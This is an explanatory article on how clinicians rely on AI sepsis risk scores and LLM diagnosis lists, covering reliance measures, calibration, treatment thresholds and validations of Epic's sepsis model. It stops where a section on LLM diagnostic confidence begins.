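# How clinicians should rely on AI risk scores and diagnosis tools, and how to record the decisions made with them

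## What does it mean to rely on an AI score or diagnosis list to the right degree?

Many clinicians now see AI output beside the patient's record, mainly of two kinds. A *risk score* is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient will have a stated outcome within a stated time. A *differential-diagnosis tool* lists possible diagnoses for a case, usually in order of likelihood. Recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. The clinician still makes the decision. Bank analysts see similar scores when they decide on credit and suspected fraud. All these tools make mistakes, so their users have to judge in each case whether to follow the output. They also have to record what happened so that someone else can judge the decision later.

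### A sepsis score and a list of diagnoses

In sepsis, an infection causes organs to fail. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that predicts sepsis. The current version, released in 2022, uses the patient's age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, medications, procedures and nursing assessments, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic counted 731 hospitals using it by August 2025.

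Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed this version through 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four US health systems. Every 15 minutes the software gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a score above a threshold sets off an alert. For their comparison, they chose the threshold in each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases, which was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) ranged from 13% to 26%. Most alerts at these thresholds are therefore false, but an alert can still justify checking on the patient because it signals a higher risk. At Michigan, 13% of patients whose score crossed the threshold developed sepsis, compared with about 4% of all patients in the analysis.

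Unlike a risk score, a diagnosis list may not include probabilities. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* gave seven LLMs patients' admission records, with statements that revealed the diagnosis removed, and asked for the ten most likely main diagnoses in order of likelihood. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* similarly asked newer models, including ChatGPT-5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for one primary diagnosis and five alternatives in each of 40 cases. Neither prompt asked for probabilities, so a physician who reads such a list learns which disease the model ranks first, but not how much more likely the model rates it than the second.

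To measure how often people rely on AI output correctly, we first need to define when the output is right. For a diagnosis list, that depends on how high the correct diagnosis must rank. On the 392 published case reports in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, GPT-4, now an old model, put the correct diagnosis first in 54.6% of cases and somewhere in its list of ten in 86.7%. Counting a list as right if the diagnosis appears anywhere on it may suit patients like the 90 in *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, who came to a specialist programme without a diagnosis and for whom one good idea could help a great deal, but it is much less suitable for a hurried reader who looks only at the top entry.

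A risk score needs a rule too. A probability of 30% is neither right nor wrong for a single patient, who either develops sepsis or does not, and only a threshold turns it into a yes or no that anyone can mark. (Whether 30 in 100 such patients do develop sepsis is a matter of calibration, which the next section takes up.)

### The four combinations

*Appropriate reliance* means following AI advice when it is right and setting it aside when it is wrong. When a clinician answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis, before seeing the AI's answer, the two may agree or disagree. If they agree, whether both are right or both are wrong, the AI only confirms what she already thought. If they disagree, she has to choose between the two answers. Keeping her own answer when the AI is right is *under-reliance*, and switching to the AI's answer when it is wrong is *over-reliance*.

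*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a clinician can also over-rely on a tool after weighing all the evidence fairly and still accepting a wrong answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, also mentions complacency as a cause of over-reliance. It mentions people's faith in their own ability and a settled view that a machine's advice is inferior as causes of under-reliance.

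Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the two kinds of disagreement into two rates:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person adopted the AI's answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

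RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) uses the same interpretation. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because if the first answer, the advice and the final answer all match, an observer can't tell whose judgement produced the final answer. They also leave out cases in which both were wrong at first and the person then reached the right answer, which they treat as collaboration because neither had proposed that answer.

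The following invented group of 100 patients shows how the rates work.

| Clinician's first answer | AI's answer | Patients | What the clinician does next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Adopts the AI's answer in 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer in 7 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

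Her RAIR is 12/20, or 60%, and her RSR is 7/10, or 70%. She under-relied eight times and over-relied three times. Alone, she would have been right for 70 patients (60 + 10), and with the AI she is right for 79 (60 + 12 + 7). The AI alone is right for 80 (60 + 20).

So the tool helped her with nine patients, but the hospital would have done slightly better by taking the AI's answer every time. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, which in this group would take 81 right answers. Her accuracy equals 60 + (20 × RAIR) + (10 × RSR), so raising RAIR by ten percentage points would add two right answers, and raising RSR by ten points would add one. If both rates were perfect, she would get 90 right, because neither she nor the AI had the answer for the other ten patients.

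### What accuracy, agreement and trust ratings leave out

Researchers often report simpler figures than these. We can call the clinician above Dr Ames and invent two colleagues, Dr Boyd and Dr Cole, who see the same 100 patients, give the same first answers and use the same AI. Dr Boyd follows the AI in 29 of the 30 disagreements. In the remaining case, the AI is right. Dr Cole switches as often as Dr Ames but is more likely to switch when the AI is wrong. She adopts its answer in 8 of the 20 cases where it is right and in 7 of the 10 where it is wrong.

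| | Accuracy | Final answer agrees with AI | Switches when they disagree | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Ames | 79% | 85% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Dr Boyd | 79% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 0% |
| Dr Cole | 71% | 85% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

Accuracy was the most common measure in the review by Raees and Papangelis, reported in 16 of the 22 experiments. It does not distinguish Dr Ames from Dr Boyd, even though he gave up every right answer that the AI contradicted. If the model got worse, say after a change in how the laboratory reports its results, his accuracy would fall with it, while she would catch some of the new errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern of automation bias as a high RAIR with an RSR close to zero. The 46 physicians in that study did not show this pattern, as both rates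 were a little under 65%. Over 736 decisions on skin disease, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with an LLM's help, but in 23 of those decisions a physician changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Eight of the 22 experiments reported agreement rates, and eight reported switch rates. These rates distinguish Dr Boyd from Dr Ames, but not Dr Ames from Dr Cole, even though Dr Cole is right about eight fewer patients than Dr Ames.

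Some experimenters measure over-reliance without asking for a first answer. They count how often the person's final answer was wrong in cases where the AI was wrong. For Dr Ames that comes to 13 out of 20, or 65%, but the count includes ten patients about whom she would have made the same mistake unaided. Only the other three errors resulted from the AI's advice. The narrower measure therefore seems fairer, but it is incomplete. An AI that wrongly confirms a doctor's first impression may keep her from ordering the test that would have corrected it, and neither RAIR nor RSR measures this effect.

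Trust questionnaires measure appropriate reliance even less directly. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something people do. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a customer may distrust a bank's adviser and still conclude that the advice is the best option available. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they trusted and meant to rely on a system correlated at only 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Trust ratings may also miss changes in reliance. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, half of them with an explanation of the AI's advice. Average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without explanations and 4.4 with them, while RAIR rose from 30% to 39%, a difference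 at the very edge of statistical significance.

High trust is a poor goal. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinical tools in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. They recommend that researchers aim for trust that the advice deserves, instead of trying to raise trust as such.

### The clinician does not know who is right

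All the rates above require knowing the correct answer, which the clinician doesn't know when she decides. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the usual definition *outcome-graded* and criticize it for two reasons. First, nobody can apply it until the outcome is known, so a patient who chose the best doctor in the world but had bad luck would count as having relied on the wrong person. Second, identical decisions can be classified differently. For example, a bank lends to two applicants with identical files after an AI predicts that both will repay, but only one does. Under the outcome-graded definition, the bank relied on the AI appropriately for the applicant who repaid and inappropriately for the one who defaulted, although it had no way to tell them apart when it made the loans.

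They propose a *strategy-graded* definition instead, under which a person relies appropriately on the AI by following it whenever she has reason to expect it to do better than she would. Her expectation may rest on the AI's track record, on features of the case or on the direction of the advice. For example, a user who knows that a tool seldom raises a false alarm may accept its alarms and scrutinise its all-clears. A rule based on the direction of the advice needs care with a sepsis score, because sepsis is rare and the score can miss many cases even when nearly all its all-clears are correct. At the thresholds that Wong and colleagues examined, between 97% and 99% of the patients below the threshold did not develop sepsis, yet 40% of the patients who did develop it were also below the threshold.

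The strategy-graded definition judges a decision by the information the person had at the time, which is how people ordinarily judge professional decisions. It is also harder to measure, because someone has to work out what a sensible person would have expected. Fok and Weld concede that clinicians who misjudge how accurate they are compared with the AI may follow the strategy faithfully and get worse results.

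### Comparing people with the best decision possible

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the missing measurement. It starts from a contradiction in the usual definition, which Dr Boyd's results illustrate. He scores 79 and the AI alone scores 80, which suggests that he should have relied on it more. But ten of his eleven errors in the disagreements came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that he should have relied on it less.

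Their remedy is to imagine a perfectly rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, and must pick one of the two answers. This decision-maker also knows how often each is right in similar cases. The *benchmark* is the rational decision-maker's expected score, the highest anyone could achieve with that information. The *baseline* is the score from always following whichever of the two is better on average. A person's *reliance level* is the share of disagreements in which she goes with the AI, and the appropriate level is the rational decision-maker's. A person over-relies if her level is higher than that and under-relies if it is lower.

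Suppose also, in the invented example, that the sepsis model does badly with patients who take a drug that slows the heart, and that the medication list is on the screen. Ten of the 30 disagreements involve such patients, and the AI is right in two of those ten cases. It is right in 18 of the other 20.

The baseline is 80, the number of patients the AI gets right on its own. The rational decision-maker trusts the clinician's first answer for the ten patients on the drug and the AI for the other 20, and is right about 60 + 8 + 18 = 86 patients. With perfect reliance the total would be 90, but nobody should blame a clinician for missing the other four, because nothing on the screen would have revealed them. The appropriate reliance level is 20/30, or 67%. Dr Ames, at 50%, under-relies, and Dr Boyd, at 97%, over-relies.

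Guo and colleagues then divide Dr Ames's shortfall of seven patients, between her 79 right answers and the benchmark of 86, into two parts. She switched 15 times. If all 15 switches had been for patients who were not taking the drug, she could have expected about 82 right answers (60 + 13.5 from the switches + 0.5 + 8 from the cases where she held firm). So four of the seven are due to switching too seldom and three to switching for the wrong patients. Guo and colleagues call these *reliance loss* and *discrimination loss* ("discrimination" here describes the person, not the model) and express each as a fraction of the gap between baseline and benchmark.

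The distinction changed the interpretation of real experiments. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They accepted its advice more often than was ideal, and the experimenters suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations had not helped. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that accepting advice too often had reduced performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have made almost no difference. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants at spotting fake hotel reviews that even the rational decision-maker gained little from their opinions. A study like that can hardly show whether people and AI do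 better together.

The method has limits that matter in medicine. It assumes a choice between two answers, which suits a sepsis alert but not a diagnosis list, since a physician may settle on the fourth entry or on an idea the list prompted but did not include. Someone also has to put a value on each kind of error, because a missed sepsis is not equivalent to an unnecessary course of antibiotics. The benchmark is hard to estimate because no two patients are alike. Guo and colleagues give an upper bound that treats each case's outcome as if it could have been known, and a lower bound that groups similar cases together. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from lay participants, who were used in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis.

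### Why the record belongs to the same problem

In the invented example, removing the medication list from the screen would reverse the assessment of Dr Boyd. Nothing would then distinguish one disagreement from another, and since the AI is right in two out of three, the best policy would be to follow it every time. Dr Boyd, with his RSR of zero, would be close to ideal, even though his answers and his patients were the same as before.

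Anyone who wants to judge a clinician's reliance afterwards therefore needs to know what the clinician could see, what they thought before seeing the AI's answer, what that answer was, what they finally decided and how the patient fared. The patient's chart will normally hold the decision and the outcome, but the other three are easy to lose. Schemmer and colleagues insist on documenting the person's first answer because, without it, no one can trace how that person would have decided unaided.

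The AI's answer can be hard to recover later. The median patient at Michigan received 93 sepsis scores, so a reviewer has to know which one was on the screen when the clinician acted. A score of 30 was well above the Michigan threshold but below Emory's, so the number alone would mislead a reviewer who did not know which threshold applied. An LLM can give a different list when asked the same question again, so rerunning the case may not reproduce what the physician read. With only the chart and the outcome, a reviewer can establish that Dr Boyd was wrong about a patient, but not whether anything he could see at the time should have made him doubt the AI.

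## When is a risk score accurate enough to act on?

If a clinician uses risk scores to decide whom to see first, only the order of the scores matters. The number itself has to be about right when she uses it to decide whether a patient's risk justifies treatment. A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate risks, so statisticians measure the two separately.

### Ranking patients and stating their risk

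*Discrimination* is a model's ability to rank patients who will have an outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a sepsis model, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk will have the outcome.

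A model can rank patients well by risk and still give probabilities that could lead to the wrong treatment. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients stay in the same order, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then appear not to need major surgery.

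An invented model that doubles every risk makes a milder example. Suppose it scores 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Risk shown | Patients who had the outcome | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4% | 10 | 2% |
| 300 | 12% | 18 | 6% |
| 150 | 28% | 21 | 14% |
| 50 | 80% | 20 | 40% |

The model's AUROC is 0.77, the same as it would be if its predicted risks matched the observed risks. A *calibration curve* reveals the error by plotting predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis. A well-calibrated model stays close to the diagonal, but here the whole curve lies below the diagonal. With real data, analysts often sort patients into tenths by predicted risk and plot one point for each tenth, as *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* describes.

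Two numbers summarise the curve. They come from fitting a straight line on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)):

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the risk shown

The *calibration intercept* is the value of a when b is fixed at 1. It should be 0, and a negative value means that the model overestimates risk overall. The *calibration slope* is the value of b when b is not fixed. It should be 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk of nearly 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the outcome, and nearly 0% for a group in which 25% do. The doubling model has an intercept of about −1.0 and a slope of about 0.75.

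Real models can do as badly. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a model for blocked coronary arteries, built on data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres. When tested on 4,888 patients at Innsbruck, in Austria, the model had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63. It overestimated risk there, although the disease rates alone would have suggested the opposite, because the disease was more common at Innsbruck (44% of patients, against 31% in the original data). Van Calster and colleagues also warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a good curve, because errors in different parts of the range can cancel out.

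The *Brier score* combines discrimination and calibration in one number. It is the average squared distance between the risk shown and what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of patients, pᵢ is the risk shown for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if that patient had the outcome and 0 if not. A lower score is better. The doubling model scores 0.069, and a model showing the observed risks would score 0.057. A model that showed everyone the average risk of 6.9% would score 0.064, so by this measure the doubling makes the model worse than one that cannot tell patients apart. Brier scores from different hospitals are hard to compare because the score also depends on how common the outcome is. Where 3% of patients develop sepsis, a model that shows everyone a 3% risk gets a Brier score of 0.029, which looks excellent even though the model cannot help clinicians identify which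 patients are at higher risk.

### The risk at which treatment is worth it

Suppose a patient has probability p of having a disease. Treating her brings a benefit B if she has it and does harm H if she does not, both compared with leaving her untreated. The expected gain from treatment is pB − (1 − p)H. This is positive when

p > H/(H + B)

If the benefit of needed treatment is nine times the harm of needless treatment (B = 9, H = 1), the threshold is 10%. Van Calster and colleagues give the same ratio for ovarian tumours, where a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary operation on a woman with cancer. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40% for this decision. At 5%, they would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, they would accept 1.5.

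The risk threshold for treatment depends on what the treatment does and on what patients value. Some researchers instead choose the threshold that maximises the Youden index, which is the share of patients with the outcome who are flagged plus the share of patients without the outcome who are not flagged, minus 1. Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats missing a cancer and operating needlessly as equally important, which is almost never true in medicine.

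With a threshold of 10%, the clinic wrongly treats the 300 patients whose risk is 6%, because the doubling model shows their risk as 12%. Treating them brings 162 units of benefit (18 × 9) and 282 units of harm, a net loss of 120. With the right risks, the clinic would treat only the two groups at 14% and 40%, for a net gain of 210. The doubling cuts that gain by more than half, to 90, even though the model still ranks patients in the same order. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called *net benefit*, which counts gains and harms in this way. A *decision curve* plots net benefit for a range of thresholds.

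Researchers tested two models that predict heart disease and stroke over ten years, using data from two million British patients. The review by Van Calster and colleagues reports the results. QRISK2 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. The NICE Framingham model ranked patients very slightly better, at 0.776, but overestimated their risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham selected 206.

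A clinic that knew its model doubled every risk could treat at a displayed 20% instead of 10%. Hospitals do something similar with Epic's sepsis score, each picking an alert threshold from its own results. Calibration then matters less for the alert. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* warns that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so a clinician who sees a score of 37 can't compare it with the risk at which she would give this patient antibiotics.

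The positive predictive value isn't enough to choose a threshold either. The 13% at the University of Michigan is an average that includes patients who scored far above the threshold of 14. Those who only just reached 14 presumably had a lower risk, and the choice between a threshold of 14 and one of 20 depends on their risk. It also depends on what the alert leads to, since a nurse's visit needs much less justification than a course of antibiotics.

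### What an alert means when the outcome is rare

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome whom a model flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag. Suppose a sepsis alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is used on two wards of 1,000 patients each.

| | Ward where 2% develop sepsis | Ward where 20% develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
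| Patients with sepsis flagged | 16 of 20 | 160 of 200 |
| Patients without sepsis flagged | 98 of 980 | 80 of 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 16/114 = 14% | 160/240 = 67% |

The alert is equally sensitive and specific on both wards, but most alerts are false on the first and most are correct on the second. Comparisons between published studies need the same caution. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a sepsis tool that its designers tested on emergency visits, 17% to 18% of which involved sepsis. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the figure after exclusions was 2% to 6%. A reader would learn little about which model is better by comparing the share of correct alerts in the two studies.

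The base rate can also change within one hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) covers 22 external tests of Epic's models. Two of them evaluated the first version of the sepsis model at Michigan, with the same threshold and nearly the same AUROC. In one, 6.6% of patients had sepsis and 12% of alerts were correct. In the other, 4.9% of patients had sepsis and 8% of alerts were correct. The lower base rate alone would have reduced the share of correct alerts from 12% to about 9%.

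Sensitivity and specificity are less stable than this arithmetic assumes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, tested the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%), so we might expect alerts to be far more reliable in the older group. In fact 14% of alerts were correct in the older patients and 23% in the younger ones. A score of 25 set off the alert at every age, and about a third of the older patients without sepsis reached it, compared with fewer than 1% of the younger ones. (The younger group had only 54 cases of sepsis, so its figures are rough.)

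### The Epic Sepsis Model and its successor

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published an outside test of the model. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Alerts could have helped most when clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, but the cases of this kind that the model flagged made up only 7% of all sepsis cases.

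Part of the gap between Epic's and Michigan's results came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered an imprecise guide to when sepsis begins. Later results were still closer to Michigan's than to Epic's. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1, covering 11 sites and more than 900,000 hospital stays, and got an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the interval around the average is a poor guide to how the tool will perform at another hospital.

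Version 1 also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards may only reflect her suspicion. When other researchers counted only the scores from before treatment began, the AUROC of version 1 fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. When Wong and colleagues ran both on the same patients, the AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of version 1's alerts were correct, about half the share for version 2. Version 2 was nearly as accurate when they counted only the scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

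These results leave out many of the earliest cases. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. This excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count available, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all cases.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* covers 198,494 hospital visits and stays at Mass General Brigham. The study is useful because clinicians could not see the scores, so the alerts could not have influenced their treatment. The AUROC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis the model was trained on, and 0.94 and 0.85 for two other common definitions. Calibration was poorer. Read as percentages, the scores would have been off by about five percentage points on average, in a population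 where only 2.9% had sepsis. No more than 50% of alerts were correct at any threshold. A threshold of 9, chosen with a method close to the Youden index, would have caught 82% of cases but flagged one visit in five. The decision curves showed a net benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms do little harm.

All these figures are calculated per patient, but clinicians see individual alerts. Tuttle and colleagues compared the two approaches. When they used one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and about 15% of alerts were correct. They then took the highest score from the previous two hours, at every hour of the stay, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts fell to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

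Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by patient makes the model look more accurate than it is. It ignores false alerts given to septic patients long before they became septic, and patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, so they had less time to trigger a false alert. Wong and colleagues also found a lower AUROC for individual scores, but it stayed between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour window. Tuttle and colleagues used the general version of the model, which had not been retrained on local patients, and averaged their results hour by hour, which may partly explain the difference.

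The two groups also reached different conclusions about silencing repeat alerts for the same patient. Wong and colleagues recommend it, and found that silencing them for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. In the Tufts data, the same eight-hour silence lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alerts blocked later correct ones. A hospital that tests only the underlying score would not notice this drop.

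Other sepsis tools vary just as much. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites emergency-department alerts with sensitivities from 10% to 100% and positive predictive values from about 6% to 54%. Wong and colleagues note that some newer models, including Duke University's Sepsis Watch, have better reported overall performance than Epic's version 2. Such comparisons are uncertain because the patients and the definitions of sepsis differ.

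None of these accuracy figures show that patients do better. Van Calster and colleagues say there is no AUROC above which a model counts as useful. The Mass General Brigham researchers found only one study suggesting that Epic's model improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alert. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alert led staff to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen without the alert saving anyone.

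### Testing and correcting a score locally

A model learns how common an outcome is where its developers collected their data. In a hospital where the outcome is rarer, it tends to overestimate risk, unless the patients' recorded characteristics explain the lower rate. Predictions can also be wrong because laboratories measure things differently or because two sonographers disagree about the same tumour. If developers fit a complicated model to too few patients, it picks up chance patterns and its predictions for new patients are too extreme.

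This last problem seems to be common. In *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, all four COVID-19 models tested in low- and middle-income countries had calibration slopes below 1, from 0.37 to 0.85. The best model's expected slope in a new country ranged from 0.45 to 1.25, so a good average result would not have shown that the model was safe to use in a particular country. The direction of the error may also depend on the outcome. A bleeding-risk score in *External validation and update of the International Medical Prevention Registry* predicted 69% more bleeding than occurred, but appeared to underestimate major bleeding.

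Calibration also changes over time. As an example, Van Calster and colleagues note that European fertility clinics began transferring fewer embryos at once and freezing more of them, which can make an older model's predictions of success wrong. Researchers at Mass General Brigham checked weekly for drift and found none, but they had less than six months of data and tracked measures of how well patients were ranked by risk, which can stay steady while calibration gets worse.

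A calibration curve can also hide errors in subgroups. If a model gives a risk of 10% to a group of patients, half of whom have a true risk of 5% and half 15%, the curve looks perfect. Wong and colleagues checked version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those expected from the groups' sepsis rates. But they compared AUROCs, which can't show whether a model overstates risk in one group and understates it in another. No model can be right for every combination of characteristics, a goal Van Calster and colleagues call utopian, but a hospital can draw a separate curve for each group with enough patients.

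A precise calibration curve requires data from many patients when the outcome is rare. One suggested minimum is 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it. If 3% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs nearly 7,000 patients to find 200 cases. A smaller hospital may have to estimate only the calibration intercept and slope.

Patel and colleagues recommend running a model silently before clinicians see its output, and monitoring it afterwards. If the model ranks patients well but its risks are wrong, the hospital can *recalibrate* it, which corrects the displayed risks without changing the model's inputs. The simplest correction changes only the intercept, and a fuller one also changes the slope. The example below applies both corrections to the doubling model.

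| Risk shown | After correcting the intercept | After correcting intercept and slope | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2% |
| 12% | 4.6% | 5.8% | 6% |
| 28% | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| 80% | 59% | 44% | 40% |

Correcting the intercept alone puts every group back on the right side of a 10% threshold, but the highest predicted risk is still far too high. Correcting the slope as well brings all four predictions close to the observed values. Neither correction changes how patients are ranked, so neither could have fixed version 1 of the sepsis model at Michigan, where the ranking was poor.

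To improve the ranking, a hospital has to retrain the model on its own patients. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits to retrain version 2, and Mass General Brigham used about 250,000. Retraining plausibly helps, but the benefit is hard to measure from these studies. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had retrained the model, so the study could not compare it with a version that had not been retrained.

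Monitoring gets harder once clinicians see the alerts. In most of these studies, the definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with failing organs, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct, even if something else caused the organ failure. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they note that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1. This makes a large effect less likely, but silent testing, in which clinicians don't see the alerts, gives cleaner evidence.

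### A risk of 12% and uncertainty about that risk

A risk of 12% expresses uncertainty about what will happen to the patient, but the estimate of 12% can itself be uncertain. Suppose a model bases its estimate on 10,000 similar patients, of whom 1,200 developed sepsis. The 95% confidence interval for the risk is then about 11.4% to 12.6%. If it had only 25 similar patients, of whom three developed sepsis, the estimate would still be 12%, but the interval would run from about 3% to 31%. More data can reduce the lack of knowledge about the risk, which statisticians call *epistemic* uncertainty, but not the element of chance in what happens to the patient, which they call *aleatory* uncertainty.

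Perhaps surprisingly, the second kind makes no difference to the treatment rule if the clinician has to decide at once. The expected gain pB − (1 − p)H rises in a straight line with p, so only the average of the plausible values matters. If 12% is a fair average in both cases, she should treat both patients at a threshold of 10%. (With only 25 similar patients, a careful modeller would also pull the estimate towards the rate among patients in general, which might take it below the threshold.)

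The difference matters when the clinician can wait or find out more. The first patient's risk is almost certainly above 10%, and looking up more similar patients would not change the decision. The second patient's true risk could easily be 5% or 25%, so a further test or a colleague's opinion is more useful, and the clinician has more reason to consider what she has noticed at the bedside. Showing an interval beside the score is one way to help her distinguish these situations, but that does not establish whether clinicians make better decisions with it.

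A risk score can be well calibrated overall and still be too inaccurate to act on for an individual patient, because a calibration curve averages over everyone with the same displayed risk, including patients unlike most of those in the training data. The upper end of the curve may also be based on very few people. An interval calculated from the number of similar patients assumes that those patients really are similar and that the hospital still treats and tests people as it did when it collected the data. If either assumption is false, a narrow interval may describe a population the patient doesn't belong to.

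The developers of Epic's sepsis model advise against relying on a score from the first hour if the patient has no blood count, because such scores varied too much in their own tests. The software can calculate a score even when measurements are missing, and at Mass General Brigham it treated a missing entry for oxygen support as if the patient were breathing room air. Two patients can therefore both have a score of 20 even though one has a full set of results and the other has just arrived.

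## Can a diagnosis tool built on a language model say how sure it is?

A hospital can recalibrate a risk score on its own patients, but a diagnosis list from an LLM usually comes with no number to recalibrate. Developers fit a risk score to patients' outcomes, but nobody fit the order of the list to outcomes. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* explains that LLMs learn to predict the next word and have no causal model of disease in the human sense. A disease may therefore rank high because published texts often mention it alongside the patient's symptoms, and journals tend to publish reports of unusual patients.

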